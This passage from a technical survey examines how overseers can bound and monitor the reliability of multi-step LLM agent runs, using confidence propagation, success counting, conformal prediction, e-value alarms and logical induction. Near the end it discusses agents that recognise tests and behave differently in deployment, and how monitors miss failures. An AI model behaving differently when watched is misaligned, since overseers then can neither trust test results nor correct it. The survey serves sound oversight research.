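ALFWorld includes a planner that computes how many actions remain before the task is done. Lin and colleagues used this planner to label a step correct if it did not increase that number. They could then measure the correlation between a step being correct and all earlier steps being correct, which determines how far the product of marginals is from the true probability that every step is correct.

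They repeated each game several times and measured the correlation within games, so that differences in difficulty between games wouldn't inflate it. The correlation was 0.035 for Qwen and 0.021 for Llama, and Llama's interval included zero. With stricter labels, the correlation was clearly positive. It was 0.178 for Qwen and 0.267 for Llama when a correct step meant an action the environment allows, and 0.395 and 0.265 when it meant progress towards the goal.

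These correlations make the product of marginals too low, as expected. Multiplying Qwen's measured success rates for the first 20 steps gives 0.490, while the observed rate of getting all 20 right was 0.622. For 50 steps the figures are 0.139 and 0.274. This is the best evidence so far for the assumption an overseer must make to use the product of marginals as a floor. But it comes from two fairly small models in one simulated household, and a stronger agent working on real software may behave differently.

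That floor also isn't a lower bound on success here, even if it is a sound lower bound on the chance of making no labelled mistakes, because the labels miss a common way of failing. Qwen made at least one labelled mistake in 201 of its 512 episodes, and about 10% of those still succeeded. Given its overall success rate, this implies that roughly 70 of the other 311 episodes failed without a labelled mistake. In those episodes, the agent presumably wandered until it ran out of steps, without ever moving further from its goal. The same calculation for Llama gives about 46 failures in 158 episodes without a labelled mistake.

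Mistakes were also hard to recover from. Qwen made its first mistake about a third of the way through an episode and Llama about a fifth of the way through, and both models gave the mistaken action a confidence of about 0.85. In around 60% of these episodes, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, as measured by the planner, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's ended in success. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage. A Markov model that gives broken states a fixed chance of repair would not capture this effect unless its states also included the number of steps left.

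A further experiment separates dependence from inflated confidence. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions, either mathematical (GSM8K) or factual (TriviaQA), to answer in one shared context or in separate ones, with 150 chains per condition. A chain succeeded if all four answers were right. The model's stated confidence averaged between 0.90 and 0.98, while its accuracy was between 0.73 and 0.79.

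Only the mathematical questions in a shared context showed a correlation distinguishable from zero, at 0.089. In that condition, the product of stated confidences averaged 0.840, the product of the actual accuracies was 0.372, and 42% of chains succeeded. Inflated confidence therefore raised the estimate by 0.468, while ignoring dependence lowered it by 0.048. In all four conditions, multiplying the confidences turned calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 per question into errors of 0.36 to 0.53 per chain. A logistic regression on simple summaries of the confidences, such as their mean and minimum, reduced the per-chain error to between 0.04 and 0.18 without modelling dependence. For an overseer with a limited budget, correcting the step confidences looks more urgent than developing a better theory of how steps depend on one another.

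### Methods that carry confidence forward

Several recent methods replace the simple product. They differ in what they pass from step to step, and none provides a guaranteed bound on the reliability of a full run.

**SAUP** gives each step an uncertainty score $u_t$ and a weight $w_t$ for how much the step matters in its situation, then adds up the weighted scores as $\sum_t w_t u_t$. It doesn't explicitly model dependence between step outcomes. The sum can rank runs by risk but isn't a probability, since doubling all the weights would double it without changing the ranking. *SAUP* (2024) acknowledges that learning the weights requires manually labelled data and that the method assumes accurate uncertainty scores for single steps. The experiments on ALFWorld and the chained questions cast doubt on that assumption, at least for scores based on stated confidence.

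**UProp** measures how unsettled the agent's decisions are. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the entropy $H$ of a decision, a standard measure of unpredictability, into an intrinsic and an inherited part. For two decisions $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$H(y_2)=H(y_2\mid y_1)+I(y_1;y_2),$$

where the last term, the *mutual information*, measures how much knowing the first decision reduces uncertainty about the second. Suppose an agent is equally likely to blame the date parser or the database, and then always edits whatever it blamed. Once the diagnosis is known, the edit is certain, so the intrinsic part is 0. All of the edit's uncertainty, one bit, is inherited.

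Computing the inherited uncertainty exactly would require exploring exponentially many decision paths. UProp samples several alternatives at each step, continues with one of them, and estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the alternatives differ. It therefore allows for dependence between decisions. Duan and colleagues tested it on operating-system tasks from AgentBench and on the question sets HotpotQA and StrategyQA, with models including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3. UProp beat methods designed for single answers by 2.3 to 11 percentage points of AUROC.

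With enough samples, the estimate provably converges to the entropy of the agent's decisions if similar earlier decisions lead to similar later ones. This entropy isn't a failure probability, since an agent that always makes the same wrong diagnosis has an entropy of zero. The method also assumes that the agent's decisions fully determine what the environment returns, so it doesn't account for unreliable tools. It normalises the total so that long runs don't score higher merely because they are long, although more steps do bring more chances to fail.

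**LProp** passes on the alternatives along with the preferred answer. In the system that Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, describe, an agent hands over a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and a vector of numbers taken from the model's internal state. When new evidence arrives, the receiver updates the weight of candidate $i$ by

$$w_i \;\propto\; \big[(1-\alpha)\,b_i+\alpha\,p_i\big]\,e^{\rho_i},$$

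where $b_i$ is the inherited weight, $p_i$ is the probability based on the new evidence alone, and $\alpha$ sets how much the evidence counts. The correction $\rho_i$ comes from a trained network. Suppose the inherited weights are 0.7 for the date parser and 0.3 for the database, and new evidence points to the database with probability 0.8. With $\alpha=0.5$ and no correction, the weights become 0.45 and 0.55, so the preferred diagnosis changes. A receiver that had inherited only "date parser, 0.7" would know that something might be wrong but would have no alternative to turn to.

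Shi and colleagues split questions into episodes in which one agent sees private evidence and hands over to another, which then sees public evidence. They compared LProp with other methods, including AUQ, which keeps confidence scores and explanations in the agent's memory and makes it reflect before acting. AUQ comes from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). Some of the AUROC results are:

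| Method | BoolQ, Qwen3-8B | BoolQ, Mistral-7B | StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LProp | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.687 |
| AUQ | 0.704 | 0.419 | 0.601 |
| SAUP | 0.590 | 0.579 | 0.507 |
| UProp | 0.558 | 0.576 | 0.462 |

LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and question set, and used the fewest tokens. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because LProp revises answers as well as scoring them, so the methods judge different sets of answers. SAUP and UProp also got their low scores in a setting they weren't designed for. Because LProp learns its update from labelled examples, it needs no independence assumption, but nothing is known about its errors on new kinds of task. The tests involve handoffs in question answering, which are very different from runs of 50 actions.

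**PropUQ-MAS** is the closest to the probability rules for chains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, treat a group of cooperating agents as a network of messages. A message is wrong if its author makes a new mistake, with probability $u$, or accepts a mistake from an earlier message. If earlier message $p$ is wrong with probability $r_p$ and the author accepts such a mistake with probability $\alpha_p$, the new message is wrong with probability

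$$r=1-(1-u)\prod_p(1-\alpha_p r_p).$$

This takes one pass through the network. In a plain chain where agents accept everything, the formula reduces to multiplying $1-u$ over the steps. It assumes that new mistakes are independent of inherited ones, and that mistakes inherited from different messages are independent of one another.

The formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Suppose two agents repeat the same claim, which is wrong with probability 0.1, and a third agent relies on both. The third agent's true risk is 0.1, but the formula gives 0.19 because it counts the same mistake twice. If the two messages are instead each wrong in 10% of cases but never wrong together, the true risk is 0.2 and the formula is slightly too low. Adding the terms, as $u+\sum_p\alpha_p r_p$, would give an upper bound however the errors are related, provided the inputs were not too low.

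The acceptance probabilities are the weakest input. An agent can't identify which messages are wrong, so Liu and colleagues have it report how far it accepts each message and use that figure. In a chain of 20 messages with $u=0.03$, the risk at the end is 46% if every agent accepts everything. If every agent reports an acceptance of 0.5, the computed risk levels off below 6% however long the chain becomes, even if the agents actually accept everything.

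Liu and colleagues tested groups of four agents on mathematics, medical questions and programming (GSM8K, MedQA and MBPP-Plus), using Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models. Adding inherited risk to the agents' local scores raised AUROC by an average of 6.1% in relative terms, but sometimes lowered it. For Gemma-3 on GSM8K in a hierarchical group, AUROC fell from 0.535 to 0.498. The only bound they prove is that the computed risk lies between 0 and 1, which is uninformative.

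**Holistic Trajectory Calibration** (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026, *Agentic Confidence Calibration*) learns from whole runs instead of applying step-by-step rules. It summarises the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens in 48 features, such as how they vary within a step and change between steps. A logistic regression fitted to labelled runs then turns the features into a probability of success. The method assumes nothing about how steps depend on one another, but it assumes that future runs resemble the labelled ones.

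They tested it on eight benchmarks with models including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3.1. These are results for the version that selects its own features:

| Benchmark | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, new method | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
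| HLE (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The improvement on HLE is mainly in average confidence. The method has learned that the agent usually fails these questions, but it is only slightly better than the agent at identifying which ones the agent gets right. Another model graded the runs and agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time, so the error in the labels may exceed the reported calibration error of 0.031. Still, 100 to 400 labelled runs were enough to fit a usable calibrator on SimpleQA, and a calibrator pretrained on other tasks had the lowest calibration error on GAIA, a tool-use benchmark it hadn't seen.

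### A credal set inside a language model

All these methods produce a single number, whereas in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) keep a set of probability distributions. They fine-tune one model several times with different settings and data samples to produce *adapters*, which are small sets of extra weights. Each adapter gives its own probabilities for the possible answers. The credal set contains these distributions and their mixtures, so an answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest that any adapter gives it.

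The model gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers that remain possible. For example, if the adapters give A a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 and no other answer more than 0.4, the model answers A. If some adapter instead gives B 0.55, the model returns both A and B.

On multiple-choice questions, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this rule committed to an answer on 73–91% of questions and was right on 89–98% of those. When the researchers corrupted the text that accompanied the questions, the rule committed less often, as it should, but still on 65–71% of questions, down from 87–92%.

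The bounds are exact for the credal set, but the set is only a sample of reasonable models. Adding another adapter can widen the intervals but never narrow them, so they are inner bounds on the range across all models that the training data would support. The intervals contained the observed accuracy in only 24 of 30 groups of answers, so they are not guaranteed bounds on accuracy.

The work covers single questions, not chains of agent steps. But a written answer is itself a chain of tokens, and the work calculates its probability under each adapter by multiplying that adapter's token probabilities. Suppose one adapter gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and another gives 0.5 and 0.9. Both give the sequence a probability of 0.45, so the interval is a single point. Taking the lowest and highest probabilities separately for each token would give an interval of 0.25 to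 0.81, because it ignores that all the tokens share the same unknown adapter. Five adapters need only five calculations, however long the answer is.

In principle, the same method would work for an agent: each adapter could evaluate the same recorded run and multiply its own confidences across the steps. But the results would show only how much the adapters disagree, and they may all make the same mistakes. Even committed answers would not be reliable enough for a long chain. If each of 20 steps depended on one such answer and errors were independent, the probability of a run without errors would be 0.67 at 98% accuracy and 0.10 at 89%.

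### Practices that hide accumulated error

Agents lose track of uncertainty most easily when one passes its conclusion to another without its confidence. Say one agent is 70% sure that the date parser causes the crash and passes on only the diagnosis. A second agent writes an edit that is 97% likely to be right if the diagnosis is, and reports 0.97. The chance that both are right is only 0.68. The clearest measurement of this loss comes from Liu and colleagues' chain of four Qwen3-8B agents answering medical questions. The last agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.600 on its own, and including the risk inherited from earlier agents raised it to 0.791.

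Averaging confidence over steps hides error. A run that needs every step to succeed is at most as reliable as its weakest step. The average of calibrated step confidences is therefore never below the run's reliability, and over many steps it is usually far above it. With 19 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.50, the average is 0.97, the minimum is 0.50, and the product is 0.41.

In one comparison in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, the minimum step confidence had the lowest calibration error, at 0.093, against 0.162 for the average and 0.174 for the last step's confidence. In another, the last step's confidence was best, at 0.188, with the minimum at 0.210 and the average at 0.215. Real step confidences are often too high or too low, and these errors can happen to make a bad rule for combining them look well calibrated. Such evidence doesn't justify an overseer adopting the average, because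 the average approaches the typical step confidence as the run gets longer, while the reliability of the run keeps falling.

Measuring calibration over all steps together hides errors at individual steps, and a correction fitted that way can leave those errors in place or make them worse. Lin and colleagues recalibrated Qwen's HotpotQA forecasts with a single correction fitted to all steps, and the pooled calibration error fell from 0.125 to 0.028. But the agent was still overconfident by 0.263 at step 4, and its overconfidence at step 6 rose from 0.320 to 0.414, though only 15 runs got that far. On ALFWorld, the same method brought Llama's pooled error below 0.001 by changing every forecast to almost the same number, about 0.11, which is the average success rate when every step counts equally. Such uniform forecasts don't help an overseer decide which run to stop.

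## Estimating the reliability of whole runs

Combining step confidences is hard partly because nobody knows exactly how the steps depend on one another. An overseer can avoid the problem by running the agent many times and counting how often it reaches the goal. Each run either succeeds or fails, and that result already reflects any clustered mistakes and repairs along the way.

### Counting successes

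Suppose a fraction $\hat R$ of $n$ independent runs succeed, and the true reliability is $R$. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits the chance of a large error:

$$P\big(|\hat R-R|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence the right side must be at most 0.05, which requires

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Keeping the error to at most 0.01 therefore takes 18,445 runs, and keeping it to at most 0.05 takes 738. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, so a chain of 500 steps needs no more runs than a chain of five, although each run takes more compute. Even 300 labelled runs keep the error to at most 0.078. The resulting interval is about a third as wide as the range from 0.358 to 0.818 in the running example.

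Counting successful runs also avoids some of the hardness results. Computing reliability exactly can be #P-hard even if every probability in a network is precise, but 18,445 simulated runs of that network are enough to estimate it within 0.01 with 95% confidence. This works because every run is drawn from the same fixed distribution. Sampling doesn't find the worst distribution in a credal set, so it gives only an inner bound there.

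The runs have to be independent draws from the tasks the overseer cares about. If an agent always succeeds at some of 100 tasks and always fails at the rest, running each task 185 times gives 18,500 runs, but the repeats add no information and the error can be as large as for 100 runs, about 0.14. Lin and colleagues had this problem with ALFWorld, where Qwen's 512 episodes covered only 134 games, so they resampled whole games to compute their intervals. They also point out that some runs can't be repeated faithfully, since an agent that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment for the next run.

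### Rare failures

An error of 0.01 is far too large for an overseer who tolerates one failure in 10,000 runs. If the failure rate is $q$, the probability that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-q)^n$. For $q=1/10{,}000$, this drops below 0.05 at 29,956 runs. So the overseer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. An overseer who plans to allow one failure needs about 47,000 runs.

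An agent that meets the requirement can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the rate the overseer permits, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on the evidence needed to certify an agent's risk, cites a 1993 paper by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini on validating extremely dependable software, where the same difficulty arises.

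Counting steps instead of runs doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. If a run fails whenever one of its 20 steps fails, each step's failure rate must be at most 1 in 200,000 for the sum of the 20 rates to stay within 1 in 10,000. Even if all steps share one failure rate, showing this takes about 600,000 correct steps, which is again 30,000 runs.

An assumption about how failures happen can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a run does damage only if the agent makes a mistake and a separate checker misses it. If the agent makes a mistake in at most 1% of runs, and the checker independently misses at most 1% of mistakes, the damage rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Testing the agent and the checker 368 times each without a failure is enough to support both 1% figures with 95% confidence overall. But the agent's mistakes may be the kind that the checker misses. Testing the checker on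 the agent's real mistakes removes the independence assumption, but an agent that makes a mistake in 1% of runs needs about 36,800 runs to produce 368 mistakes. Planting mistakes takes far fewer runs, though planted mistakes may be easier to catch.

### Conformal prediction for chains of reasoning

Counting gives one figure for all runs, whereas *conformal prediction* uses past examples to decide how much of each new output to trust. It scores each example by how badly a method did on it. Suppose there are 99 past examples and one new one from the same source. The new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it exceeds the 95th smallest of the past scores with probability at most 5%. The only assumption about the distribution is that the examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally probable. The bound holds even if the scores measure performance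 poorly.

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses conformal prediction to filter answers from language models. The method splits an answer into claims and deletes those whose confidence falls below a threshold. It sets the threshold using answers that people have checked. The method could guarantee that 80–90% of the filtered answers were correct while keeping most of the original text.

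Judging claims one at a time doesn't work for reasoning, where a step may be useless without an earlier one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a claim-by-claim filter deletes a second expression for the slope of a line but keeps the next step, which sets the two expressions equal. The paper requires *coherent factuality*, which means that each claim must be deducible from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge.

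One method has a language model split a solution into claims and draw a graph of which claims rely on which. The model then answers the question five more times, and a claim that rarely reappears gets a high risk score. The method deletes every claim whose score is above a set limit, along with any claim that relies on a deleted one. To set the limit, human annotators check a set of calibration solutions, which shows how high the limit can go for each solution before an error gets through. With 99 calibration solutions and a permitted error rate of 10%, the method chooses a limit that lets errors through in at most nine of them.

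For a permitted error rate $\alpha$, Rubin-Toles and colleagues prove that the remaining claims in a new solution are coherently factual with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The guarantee requires only exchangeability, so it holds even if the graphs are bad. On competition mathematics problems, the method reached 90% factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. With a permitted error rate of 5%, asking the model to complete the filtered solutions reduced its error rate from 28% to 10%, compared with 26% when the filter judged claims separately.

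The guarantee only limits errors, so a filter could meet it by deleting everything. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free filtered solutions contained a correct final answer. Filtering also suits text better than actions, because an overseer can delete a doubtful claim from a solution but can't take back an email that the agent has already sent.

Dependence between claims is not a problem here because the whole solution counts as one example. It becomes a problem if an overseer treats the steps of a run as exchangeable examples, since each step builds on the ones before. Even valid guarantees for single steps don't by themselves guarantee the whole run, as Lin and colleagues also warn. Because failure probabilities add up, a 95% guarantee for a 20-step run would need a 99.75% guarantee for each step, which takes at least 399 calibration runs. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification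 for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes a better approach, PASC, which uses the worst score over all stages as the run's single score. The guarantee then covers all stages jointly, and a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration runs.

PASC doesn't solve the separate problem of drift between tasks. A threshold calibrated on competition mathematics has no guarantee of working on tax returns. Some methods adjust the threshold as new outcomes arrive, or give more weight to the most relevant past examples, but they don't address dependence between stages.

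### Evidence that multiplies across steps

Hoeffding's bound holds when the overseer fixes the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks the result after every run and stops when it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Watching a single run step by step raises the same problem, and the steps are also dependent. *E-values* can handle both the repeated checking and the dependence.

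An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if a certain hypothesis is true. One can think of it as the payoff from betting 1 against the hypothesis. Suppose a bettor stakes everything they have at each step, and the payoff factor $e_t$ has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that happened before step $t$. Their wealth $M_t=e_1e_2\cdots e_t$ then satisfies

$$E[M_t\mid\text{past}]=M_{t-1}\,E[e_t\mid\text{past}]\le M_{t-1}.$$

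Such a process is a *test supermartingale*, or a *test martingale* if the two sides are equal. The steps may depend on one another in any way, because each bet is conditioned on the history. Survival factors can be multiplied for the same reason.

*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, says that if the hypothesis is true,

$$P\big(M_t\ge 1/\alpha\text{ for some }t\big)\le\alpha .$$

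The idea behind the proof is that a bettor who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20 has an expected final wealth of at most 1, so their probability of reaching 20 is at most 1/20.

The hypothesis that every step succeeds with probability at least 0.95, whatever happened before, can be tested with a bet that pays 3 after a failure and $0.85/0.95\approx0.895$ after a success. The expected payoff is exactly 1 if the success probability is 0.95 and less if it is higher, so it is at most 1 for every distribution in the credal set. If four of the first 16 steps fail, the wealth is $3^4\times0.895^{12}\approx21$, enough for an alarm at 20. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the alarm ever goes off is at most 5%, however long the run. But evidence can build up slowly. If 15% of steps actually fail, the wealth typically takes about 43 steps to reach 20, more than twice the length of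 the running example.

In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) extend this to models that give a credal set for the next state after every history, provided that each set has finitely many extreme distributions. They prove that for any monitor that respects the limit on false alarms, some betting monitor raises the alarm at least as early on every history the model allows.

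However, the choice of bets strongly affects how long detection takes. In one of their simulations, an agent moves along a row of 13 cells in a wind that the model doesn't include. A bettor who knew about the wind would raise the alarm after about 130 steps on average. A monitor that learned from the agent's coordinates needed about 350 steps, and one that learned about each transition separately needed about 2,100. Such monitors can test the ranges assumed in the bounds for imprecise Markov chains. The absence of an alarm doesn't confirm the ranges, though, since the run may have been too short or the bets poor.

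Betting also lets a developer decide during testing when to stop. *CELEUS* (2026) applies this approach to estimates of a language model's performance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next session shows a new kind of failure. This probability cannot rise as the list of known failures grows, so an upper bound from earlier sessions remains valid later.

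The method was tested on recorded sessions of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. Getting the bound below 10% took 3,045 labelled sessions on average. When a cheap automatic labeller did most of the labelling, the number of careful labels fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

### Alarms during a run

An overseer rarely knows during a run which steps were correct, so most alarms for agents use scores from a *verifier*, a model that judges the run so far. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, test the hypothesis that a run will succeed. Their evidence against it is the ratio

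$$M_t=\frac{p_0(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_1(s_1,\dots,s_t)},$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_t$ are the scores so far, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are their probability densities in failing and successful runs. If these densities were known, Ville's inequality would give the alarm threshold directly. In practice, E-valuator estimates the ratio from labelled runs, usually a few hundred, and the inequality no longer applies exactly. It therefore sets the threshold using the highest value that $M_t$ reached in each of a separate set of successful runs. To be 95% sure that at most 5% of successful runs trigger an alarm, it needs at least 59 successful runs in that set, by the same calculation as for rare failures.

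On HotpotQA, with a false-alarm limit of 40%, E-valuator caught 78% of the failing runs and stopped 31% of the successful ones. The raw verifier scores caught 84% of the failing runs but stopped 60% of the successful ones, which is over the limit.

A simpler alarm may do nearly as well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests an alarm that goes off as soon as the verifier's score drops below a single calibrated threshold. On mathematics problems, it caught a comparable share of wrong solutions earlier, about halfway through. A version of E-valuator that used Ville's threshold directly exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on one of the two models tested, which shows the risk of applying Ville's inequality to an estimated ratio.

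The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. With false alarms limited to about 30%, monitors using a trained verifier caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while those using the model's own token probabilities caught about half.

*CURA* (2026) tests alarms for agents that operate a computer. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, its calibrated threshold caught 41% of failing runs in held-out tests and flagged 5.6% of successful ones. If 70% of all runs succeed, 79% of runs without an alarm succeed, so the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence of success. A betting version had a false-alarm rate of 9.7% and raised alarms earlier, but caught fewer failures.

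A limit on false alarms protects good runs from interruption, but an overseer who has to accept or reject a run needs a limit on missed failures. Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses provides this limit, although calibration then requires failing runs. Collecting 59 failures from an agent that fails 1% of the time takes about 5,900 runs.

### Averages and worst cases

Success rates from counting are averages over a distribution of tasks, and so are the guarantees from conformal prediction. Suppose 95% of tasks are easy, and the agent succeeds at 99% of the easy tasks but only 20% of the hard ones. Its average reliability is about 0.95, and 18,445 runs will confirm that, but a user with a hard task has only a 20% chance of success. If the share of hard tasks rises to 30%, average reliability falls to about 0.75. An overseer can test each kind of task separately, but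 needs the full number of runs for each.

These methods also require labels showing which runs succeeded. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) treats missing correctness labels as the defining feature of real-world evaluation. A grader who mislabels 2% of runs can shift the measured reliability by 0.02, however many runs there are. When failures are rare, a grader who misses half of them doubles the number of clean runs required. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) requires no labelled calibration data, but its guarantee covers a signal from the reasoning process, not the correctness of the answer.

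The most serious gap arises if the agent behaves differently when tested. Let $\eta$ be the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between testing and use. The failure rate in use can then exceed the rate in testing by up to $\eta$. An $\eta$ of 0.001 is ten times the failure rate that 30,000 clean runs were supposed to rule out.

If testing and use differ only in their mix of tasks, and the difference is known, Li and colleagues' method can correct for it by giving more weight to tasks that are more common in use. But reweighting can't correct for an agent that recognises tests and behaves differently on the same tasks. Li and colleagues observe that past trials carry no information about the next one if the probability of failure can change arbitrarily between trials.

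A lower probability from a credal set is a worst case rather than an average. In the example with easy and hard tasks, a set that allows every mix gives a lower bound of 0.20. If the overseer makes the set wide enough, it can also include an agent that behaves worse in use than in tests. But the overseer can't tell from test data how wide the set must be, and ranges estimated from test logs leave such behaviour out. Sampling error matters even if behaviour never changes, because the 20 estimated step ranges must all be right at once. As with conformal guarantees for single steps, 95% confidence in the whole set requires 99.75% confidence in each range.

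## Theories of reasoners with limited computation

When the exact interval for a run takes too long to compute, the overseer is unsure about a number that their information already determines. Resolving this uncertainty requires more calculation, not more data. Ordinary probability theory can't represent it. The statement "the lower probability of success in this network is at least 0.62" is either provable or refutable, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must give it a probability of 1 or 0 from the start. Agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies reasoning agents mathematically, offers several accounts of what to believe when the full calculation would take too long.

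### Prices that no fast trader can beat

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays 1 dollar if the statement is true. Each day a slow *deductive process* proves a few more statements, and the reasoner posts new prices. Traders are programs that compute their orders from the price history, in time polynomial in the day number.

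A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are unbounded, counting every combination of truth values that the deductive process hasn't yet ruled out. A reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices.

Let A be the statement that a patched date parser reads every line of a certain log file, and B the statement that the report generator handles everything the parser produces. Both are about known programs, but checking them might take years. Suppose a share of A costs 70 cents and a share of "A and B" costs 75. A trader can sell "A and B", buy A and keep 5 cents. If the trader ever has to pay out on the share it sold, its share of A will pay it the same amount. If the gap never closed, the trader could repeat this every day and gain without limit, so in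 a logical inductor the gap must eventually close. But the logical induction criterion permits any finite gain, so it doesn't rule out a gap that lasts 1,000 days and earns the trader 50 dollars.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to compute such prices. Their algorithm merges all efficient traders into one, adding another each day. It uses budgets to cap the traders' losses and gives later traders smaller weights. It then searches for prices at which the merged trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, however the open statements turn out, so the total gain never exceeds 1 dollar. If any single trader could exploit the market, the merged one could too, so none can. Suitable prices always exist because the rules require traders to respond continuously to price changes. Without that requirement, no price would work for the statement "this statement costs less than 50 cents",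 since a trader could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more.

Under this criterion, prices converge, and the limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution in which every theorem has probability 1. Prices can also be accurate long before a proof is found. Suppose a fast program writes out one provable claim a day, and the $n$th claim takes $2^n$ days to prove. The price of the $n$th claim on day $n$ still approaches 1 as $n$ grows. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that any fast method of spotting a pattern is also a trading strategy, so a trader could exploit prices that never reflected the pattern. If 97% of the claims in a different sequence are true and no similarly fast method can tell which, the price approaches 0.97. A logical inductor therefore ends up with calibrated confidence in each reasoning step, at least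 for steps that are calculations.

These guarantees are all asymptotic, and the theory sets no limit on how long convergence takes. Replacing the prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers would still leave a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days can't give a trader unlimited gains. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable function gives, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays close to 1. With such a function, a program could use the prices to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do for every sentence. For a finite run, exhaustive calculation would find the exact interval in a known time, but the criterion guarantees nothing about the price before then.

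So this theory gives an overseer no error bound for a 20-step run. Even the coherence of the limiting prices would help little, because coherence alone guarantees only the Fréchet bounds. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Independent until shown otherwise

An overseer who needs an estimate now could use a *heuristic estimator*. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, define it as an efficient program that takes a quantity and arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Without information about how $X$ and $Y$ are related, it estimates the average of $XY$ as the average of $X$ times the average of $Y$. An argument that they are related can override this *presumption of independence*.

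Their small example is a circuit with three random input bits, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two AND gates gives 1. If the estimator presumes independence at every gate, it finds a probability of 3/8 for each AND gate and

$$\tfrac38\times\tfrac58+\tfrac58\times\tfrac38=\tfrac{30}{64}\approx0.47$$

for the output. But the two AND gates share an input and usually agree. They differ for only two of the eight possible inputs, so the true probability is 0.25. An argument that both gates give 1 a quarter of the time would correct the estimate, since $\tfrac38+\tfrac38-2\times\tfrac14=\tfrac14$.

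Presuming independence can make an estimate too low or too high. Among numbers up to $N$, about one in $\ln N$ is prime, so the presumption predicts that $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime for about one $x$ in $(\ln N)^2$. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30%, mainly because $x+2$ is odd whenever $x$ is. The presumption predicts just as many prime pairs of the form $x$ and $x+1$, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair because one of the two numbers is always even. Similarly, if each of 20 steps succeeds in 95% of an agent's runs, the default estimate of the probability that all 20 succeed is 0.358. An argument that every batch contains exactly one corrupt file, so that some step always fails, lowers the estimate to 0. An argument that stale data cause all the failures, so that the steps fail together, raises it to 0.95.

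Successive arguments can also move an estimate up and down. Christiano and colleagues estimate the chance that $a^4+b^4=c^4$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Their default estimate is 2.8%. Ruling out one small case lowers it to 2.3%, and noticing that every multiple of a solution is also a solution lowers it to 1.4%. The uneven spacing of fourth powers then raises it to 1.7%, and their remainders after division by 5 raise it to 2.2%. Fermat's last theorem says there is no solution. For cubes, the default estimate is near certainty that a solution exists, but there is none. These percentages cover only the uncertainty due to chance, not the risk that somebody has overlooked a connection, which is the risk that matters when steps may depend on one another.

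Christiano and colleagues show that if one estimates each probability as the midpoint of the bounds one can prove, the estimates can be inconsistent. Suppose A and B are two yes-or-no facts about which nobody can prove anything. The provable range for the probability that both are true is 0 to 1, so the midpoint is 1/2. The same holds for "only A", "only B" and "neither", so the four probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1.

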